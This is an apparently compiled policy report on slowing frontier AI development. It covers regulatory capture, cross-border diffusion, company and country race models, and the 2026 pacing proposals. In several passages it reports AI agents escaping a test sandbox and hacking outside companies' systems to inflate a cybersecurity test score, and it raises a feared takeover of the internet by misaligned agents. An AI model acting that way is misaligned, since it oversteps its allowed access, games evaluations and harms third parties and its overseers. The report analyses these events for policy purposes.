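# Regulatory capture and the spread of AI across borders as limits on slowing frontier AI development

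## What slowing frontier AI means and what might prevent it

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the companies that build them. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer medical questions and help run experiments, whereas older AI systems each did one job. The few companies that build these models include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States, and Moonshot AI and several other competitors in China. In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies began to argue that the field was moving too fast for its safety work to keep up. Sceptics doubt that anyone can slow it. Some expect industry to shape the rules to serve its own interests, and some expect the technology to advance in, or spread to, places where the rules do not apply.

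### Compute and self-improvement

Compute means the chips and computing time that companies use to train, study and run AI models. Training a model takes weeks or months on specialised chips in data centres, while software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The same chips can also run the finished model for customers, which is called inference, or run experiments that lead to the next model. The way a company divides its compute is therefore a fair sign of how hard it is pushing to develop AI. For example, Anthropic reported that safety work took 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Because chips are physical objects, they are also a natural target for export controls, the laws that restrict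 the sale or transfer of chips, equipment or models abroad.

AI models now do part of AI research. When AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its end point, which would be a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Nobody has reached that point, but according to Infobae, Anthropic estimates that since August 2026 its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and had some part in more than 90% of it. A slowdown that lets this process continue inside the companies may have little effect on the pace of AI development.

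### Pause, pacing and delayed release

A pause is a temporary halt to improving frontier capabilities. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which the government requires companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers, leaving none for training or research. This pause also covers the models that companies keep for internal use. Individual companies have already paused briefly. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training new models in the summer of 2026 after internal models had hacked into other organisations' systems, and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

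Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. There is less agreement on how to do it. One option from Lifland and colleagues might require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave about 5% for everything else. Another would let companies use a model to automate AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after they finished training it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find the word "pacing" vague. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, they propose that the government identify the kinds of automated research that carry severe risks, and then encourage companies to move people and compute from those to safety work and practical applications.

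Delaying a model's release changes only the date the public gets it, so development inside the company doesn't slow. Suppose that in September a company is six months from finishing a much stronger model. If it pauses for six months or works at half speed, it finishes the following September instead of in March. If it delays only the release by six months, it finishes in March and uses the model in its own research before starting to sell it in September. Customers get the model at the same time in all three cases.

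This is close to ordinary practice. Fist and Khan observe that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, has said that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Governments can impose the same kind of delay. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market for a couple of weeks, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The order restricted who could use those models but did not limit the training of the next ones.

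A delay may still matter to rivals, because they cannot copy a model without access to it. *America First*, a Substack essay, raises the possibility that American companies could jointly limit what they make public and still keep their lead, though its author calls this speculation.

### Two ways a slowdown could fail

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The objection to slowing AI is that frontier companies have a direct stake in the wording of any rule, and will use their ample money and large share of the expertise to shape it. On this view, the rule ends up either too weak to slow anyone or advantageous to the companies that shaped it.

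A hypothetical country forbids companies to train any model above a certain size until an auditor has approved their safeguards. Few people in its government understand training, so the ministry borrows engineers from the two largest AI companies to write the details. The final text lets each company choose its own auditor and exempts models that the public never uses. An audit costs ten million dollars, which the two companies can easily afford, but three smaller rivals cannot and give up. The two companies carry on as before, so AI development is as fast as it was before the law.

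People also make this charge against the proposals themselves. Garekar reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, said the call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, smacked of "regulatory capture". On this view, companies already ahead want rules that will hold back newer ones.

Cross-border diffusion is the spread of AI capabilities, by any channel, from the country that developed them to others. "Diffusion" here does not refer to image-generating diffusion models or to businesses adopting AI. The objection based on cross-border diffusion is that even if companies at home obey a rule and slow down, development will continue or catch up abroad, and the world will reach the same capabilities not much later than it would have without the rule.

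Suppose, in another invented example, that Country A holds its AI companies to half speed and enforces the limit well. The best company in Country B starts nine months behind and faces no limit. It keeps up full speed by buying access to A's public models and training its own on their answers. After eighteen months, it has made eighteen months of progress and A's companies have made nine, so they are level. Meanwhile, a developer from A has built its newest data centre in Country C, which has no rule at all.

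In this story, A's policy is a unilateral slowdown, in which one company or country slows down while its rivals continue at full speed. B's company practises distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If A's companies had published open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, B's company would not have needed to buy access. The developer that builds in Country C engages in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules.

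The nine months are a raw lead, meaning the time since the leader, the company or country with the most capable models, had the follower's current capability. This can differ from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. A follower with far fewer chips might need much longer than nine months, while one that can copy freely might need less. The example also assumes that B's speed does not depend on A's, which is open to doubt. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

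Regulatory capture and the spread of AI across borders act at different points. A rule that capture has made ineffective slows no one, so it gives rivals abroad no new advantage. Cross-border spread is a problem for rules that still have some effect.

### The calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody had a good use for the extra months. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment (whether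 they pursue the aims their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Three years later, in June 2026, Anthropic itself said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, Scientific American reported. The statement came around the time the company published its report on self-improvement. Some readers overstated this position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), for example, describes the report as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause. It also says that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before.

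On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped the sealed environment in which it was testing them and reached the internet. They had then hacked into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

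About a week later, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the number later passed 1,300. They warned that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The text does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The signatories agreed on little beyond this request. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and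 possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support in statements to CNN, reported by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It goes further than the employees' request, because Amodei wants companies to slow down now. He says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so.

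He gives two reasons for his change of position. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly, he writes, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Public evidence for this was thin at first. Fist and Khan note that, as of August, an independent index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration, but such an index can only cover models that outsiders can test. In November the nonprofit METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential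 RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by steady progress with a single jump, but that the unreleased models rule out this explanation.

The other reason is the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of line with its developers' intentions, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

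1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Antitrust law can forbid competitors to make such agreements, so this step needs help from governments.
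3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the global step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement, which AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists from easiest to hardest. The first is a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The second is testing models before release, the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is full pacing or even a pause. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports tighter limits on the chips that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead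 at the same time, a tension his essay leaves unresolved.

Garekar reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump, who sees AI as a contest with China, refused, as did Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. China's foreign ministry spoke of "fear-mongering", according to Forlini (2026) in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

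In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that he still wants to slow it. By then Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

Whether slowing frontier AI can work depends on whether a company or country that slows down falls behind, whether national rules can slow a technology that other countries can build or copy, and who shapes those rules. On the last point, Karpf (2026) remarks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company whose head proposes the rules is the one currently winning the race.

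## What happens to a company that slows down alone

A company that slows down while its rivals keep going expects to lose customers first. Anthropic described the problem to investors in the October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and the company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. It also said it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

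Customers do leave. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology and then began pushing their staff towards in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Over the same months, daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third.

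Compute contracts make lost sales harder to absorb. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, according to Yeni Şafak. It owes that money even if its sales fall, while its customers mostly pay only for what they use. If growth disappoints, the company could run short of cash and default on some of its financing, a risk included in its filing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down.

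The effect on staff is less clear. Safety work competes with model development for skilled researchers, so a cautious company has fewer people building its next model. But moving quickly can also drive staff away. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

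Finally, companies use their best models to build the next ones. A company that falls behind does its research with weaker models than its rivals, so its lag could grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On his reading, Anthropic will host embedded evaluators even if no other company does, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

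### A race in which caution costs the win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) turned this worry into a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

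Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n teams, each one's best choice, given that the others choose the same way, is

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and four teams choose 1/4, so the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The reason is that extra safety benefits a team only if it wins, which happens less often in a crowded race, while cutting safety by a given amount improves its odds by as much as before. A large μ makes the race safer, because skill then decides the winner more than risk-taking does.

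Letting teams see each other's capability can make disaster more likely. If two teams with e = 1 have this information, the weaker team will drop all its precautions to win, so the stronger team must limit its safety level to the size of its lead. When capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3, so average safety falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Most of the harm comes from close races, in which both teams now know that any caution could make them lose.

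The model has one winner, lets each team choose only once, and doesn't include time. It therefore explains why a team would skimp on safety, but not how many months a company would lose by slowing down or how its rivals would respond.

### Gan's model of competing companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the calendar. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies go through it side by side. Each spends 5% of its compute on safety research and divides the rest between customers and research into stronger models. At full speed a company puts 50% into that research and finishes in 18 months. With Gan's baseline numbers filled in, a company that puts x percent of its compute into research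 finishes after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a company halves its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root of 50/25 is 1.414, and the bracket on the right equals 1.828. Multiplying them and adding 1 gives 3.586, which is 2 to the power 1.842, so T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving its research share therefore delays the company by about four months. The delay is short partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so halving research compute cuts the pace by only about 30%. In addition, the company's total compute doubles every six months whether or not it slows down, so a slower company does its later research with more chips.

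Only one company can win the commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves its chances. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. Slowing down lowers the risk of a catastrophe, which at any one company would destroy the value of all three. A company that slows down therefore makes its rivals safer too, but it isn't rewarded for that benefit. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

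Suppose one of three companies is deciding whether to finish a month later. By waiting, it would lose 0.25% of the value at stake, because money is worth less the later it comes, and a further 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize would fall. The month must therefore reduce the danger to the company by at least 2.75%. But the company's own research creates only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay brings only a third of the benefit of a delay by all three. It will wait only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. A common rule would delay all three together without changing their odds of winning, so the companies would accept another month under it for a reduction of only 0.25%.

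The table shows what happens when Gan removes each force separately and when a common rule removes both. The 37-month figure comes from applying the formula to Gan's research share for that case.

| | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
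| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

After 69 months the company's compute has doubled more than eleven times, so even 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the company owned at the start.

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap, because each force strengthens the other. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. The contest is therefore the main cause of the gap only if the race is very dangerous.

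### One company's restraint

Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The last column below gives the restrained company's chance of winning the prize, derived from Gan's formulas for arrival dates and odds. That chance is 33% when all three race.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one company restrained | Catastrophe, all three restrained | Restrained company's chance of the prize |
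|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A company that slows as much as the common rule would require gives up almost all chance of winning the prize, and achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. Its rivals slow down somewhat, because they have less reason to hurry once a competitor is out of contention, though they might speed up instead if the prize were smaller.

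Gan assumes, however, that each company keeps some value whether or not it wins the race, and that value is more likely to survive a slower race. By his payoff formula, a company that cuts its research to 10% ends up with about the same expected value as before, because its better chance of surviving roughly offsets its worse chance of winning. A company that cuts to 0.06% loses about a fifth of its expected value. Moderate restraint holds little to fear for a company that believes the race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, but one that puts the risk at 5% would see mostly a lower chance of winning.

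Several of these numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, while the 69 months are a result. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, a prize worth half of the industry's total value, and the rates at which compute grows and safety research pays off. He then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose exactly 50%, so his finding that the contest explains most of the racing depends on companies racing that hard. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push companies past a 50% share without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff.

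In the model, the benefit of delay also depends on safety research building up knowledge before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. If research produced no such knowledge, a longer takeoff would only prolong exposure to risk, and even companies under a common rule would choose not to slow down.

Gan also leaves out revenue during the takeoff. A company that slows down could use some of its research compute to serve customers, which might bring in more money at first. Later it would have older models to sell, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that customers soon lose interest in those.

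### More companies, more openness

In Gan's model, as in that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding companies makes the race more dangerous. Two companies would each put 11% of their compute into research and run a 53% risk of catastrophe, while four would each put in 95%, the most the model allows, and run an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new company adds danger, the companies may do less research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn (2026), reaches a similar result with the industry's total resources held fixed. In Gan's summary, it finds that splitting those resources among more companies shifts the companies towards speed. More competitors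 can therefore make the race worse even if they don't add chips.

Full openness has the opposite effect in Gan's model. If every company immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each company's research also moves all the others forward, so the company faces all the danger its research adds. Both reasons to race disappear, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Real publication would fall well short of this. A company that publishes a few months late keeps a head start for those months, and one that holds some research back has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals can also read whatever the companies publish.

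This is consistent with the earlier result that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results involve different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how far ahead its rival is and can only adjust its own caution. In Gan's model, companies receive their rival's discoveries, which removes the lead.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) give another reason to make rivals' progress visible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two companies that share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance while the safe level of capability gradually rises. According to Gan, they find that permanent racing can persist when the risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain. A company that cannot see its rival's progress cannot tell whether the rival is also holding back. Armstrong, Bostrom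 and Shulman's warning about information fits one short race better than a long contest in which companies can watch and respond to each other, because the teams in their model choose only once and have no ongoing restraint to protect.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not far enough along by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including senior technical leaders, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14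 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into stronger ones. The wait does not apply to safety research.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's contest, finishing six weeks behind two tied rivals would lower a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%.

The effect on dangerous capabilities looks even smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale work will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown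 in AI Development* (2026). The two views are compatible because the next model may well arrive weeks late, but discoveries made in the meantime will go into it and its successors.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the delays are modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. That also weakens the fear that a company must drop out of the race if it lacks the newest model for its research. A short wait sets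 the company back, but its lag need not grow out of control.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is poor evidence that investors like slowdowns. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Anthropic had also disclosed in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, so anyone who had read it already knew about the delay. The company had just released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so its customers were not left waiting for one. The post adds that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original training date or the new one.

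The episode shows at most that a rich company can withstand a short delay between releases. We can't tell from it what would happen to one that halved its research for a year.

### Companies that fell behind

Past reversals give some idea of whether a company that loses its lead can regain it. Weber and Renbarger wrote in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (September 2025) that a year earlier Anthropic had been one of several smaller companies behind Google and OpenAI. By September 2025, they wrote, it was catching up with OpenAI and expected its annualized revenue to rise from about $1 billion to $9 billion within the year.

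Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, Tech Trenches reports. In the third quarter, Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI. thezvi attributes this to the strength of OpenAI's Astra and the quality of Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked. He judged that Anthropic had the best model again after it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and he expected its growth to recover. According to Yeni Şafak, none of the three big sellers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) has held the market lead for long.

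These cases count against the claim that a company which falls a few months behind becomes permanently second-rate. They are weaker evidence about a deliberate slowdown, because Anthropic caught up in 2025 by working at full speed, and in 2026 it withheld a finished model but kept developing others. It also had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, which few companies could match. AI now does far more of the research than it did in 2025, so a gap of several months may be harder to close now.

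### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to the fear of falling behind is a "Race to the Top", in which one company can show that a responsible practice works, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then pushes the others to copy it. He does not use the term to mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his hiring example, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

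If Amodei is right, Gan's model leaves out something important, because its companies have no employees to lose and no reputation to protect. A careful company would benefit from its care, and its rivals would have a reason to follow that is unrelated to the prize for winning the race. Amodei admits that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that by racing to superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to copy the racing too. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

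Companies have copied one another's safety commitments. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, other leading companies released similar policies. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had dropped its original commitment to define the safeguards for the next level of danger before reaching the current one. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, though thezvi writes that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

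Both practices require a company to spend money and give up some secrecy, but they barely slow it down. A rival can copy them and keep developing AI at nearly the same pace. For the same reason, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies begin by publishing who has the power to stop a model, which any of them could do alone because it slows nobody down.

The race to the top would solve the problem of slowing down alone only if rivals copied delays too. The best evidence would be a company that postponed training after Anthropic did, without being forced to by a law or an accident, and kept to the delay when a competitor released something better. Outsiders would need to be able to confirm the dates. It would also help to know whether researchers had turned down job offers from faster companies because of their speed, since so far Amodei is the only source for his account of hiring.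 OpenAI's first response does not meet this standard. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports. Amodei does not expect example to be enough, and he wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next.

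## The arms-race argument between governments

Congress could make every American frontier company wait before using a new model for research, as Amodei proposes, and none would lose ground to another. But Chinese companies would not have to wait. No authority can impose the same rule on both the United States and China, so their governments would fear falling behind each other, just as companies do.

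### The argument and those who make it

The argument has three steps:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain decisive power over the others.
2. The rival will keep advancing whatever the leader does.
3. A leader that slows down therefore hands its lead, and the power that comes with it, to the rival.

Trump made the arms-race argument on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His administration had taken this line from the start. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Sacks also rejected a slowdown, but he did so by alleging regulatory capture.

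*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the assumptions this view requires. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters of racing assume that companies can build it soon, and that a country that controls it while its rivals do not will have a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. They also assume that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some other country is racing for it or soon will be. On these assumptions, a government should avoid any rule that slows its own companies and should try to slow its rival's.

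Amodei agrees with much of this, and wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Unlike Trump, he argues that the American lead gives companies in democracies room to slow down, though Chinese projects will pull ahead if they slow by more than the lead allows. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants Washington to bar sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, stop smugglers, and keep Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in 2024, writing that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it for safety work at the critical moment.

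The United States' lead over China may be too small for the slowdown Amodei wants. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six or seven months behind. By Amodei's own reasoning, then, the United States could not safely take the whole year or two alone, and he accepts that pacing AI development worldwide requires cooperation with China.

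### China's reply

China's government responded on 14 September, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run *Global Times* had been harsher the day before, calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" whose apparent concern for global security hid a plan to contain China.

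The essay appeared days after three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

Chinese officials also worry about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But some of the worry is about American power. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) describes an essay in which a top security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for AI governance among developing countries.

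None of these replies addresses whether China would slow down if the United States did. They are mainly objections to the other half of Amodei's plan, the chip restrictions. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press, in a report ABC News carried, that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

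### Three ways to describe the contest

Game theory offers several models of this situation, and they suggest different remedies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) moves from competing companies to two rival countries, each choosing whether to pause its development or advance. The table gives the payoff to the country making the choice, and the same numbers apply to both countries.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
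|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each payoff is the value that the country can expect to keep, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1, and full strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless only one of them advances. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four results are:

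- Mutual restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- Unanswered advance: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Mutual race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, though each would get 2.5 if both paused. Good intentions don't help, because a country does better by advancing even when it knows its rival will pause. Something has to change the payoffs, such as monitoring backed by a credible response to any country that advances.

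Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence guides the worth he gives to survival or control. The result depends on them, as a calculation that is not in his paper can show. Keep every other input fixed and let p be the probability that a lone advance ends in catastrophe. An unanswered advance is then worth

(1 − p) × 5 − 0.8

which equals the 2.5 of mutual restraint when p is 0.34. At Gan's 20%, a government gains by advancing alone. Above 34%, it would rather pause as long as its rival does too.

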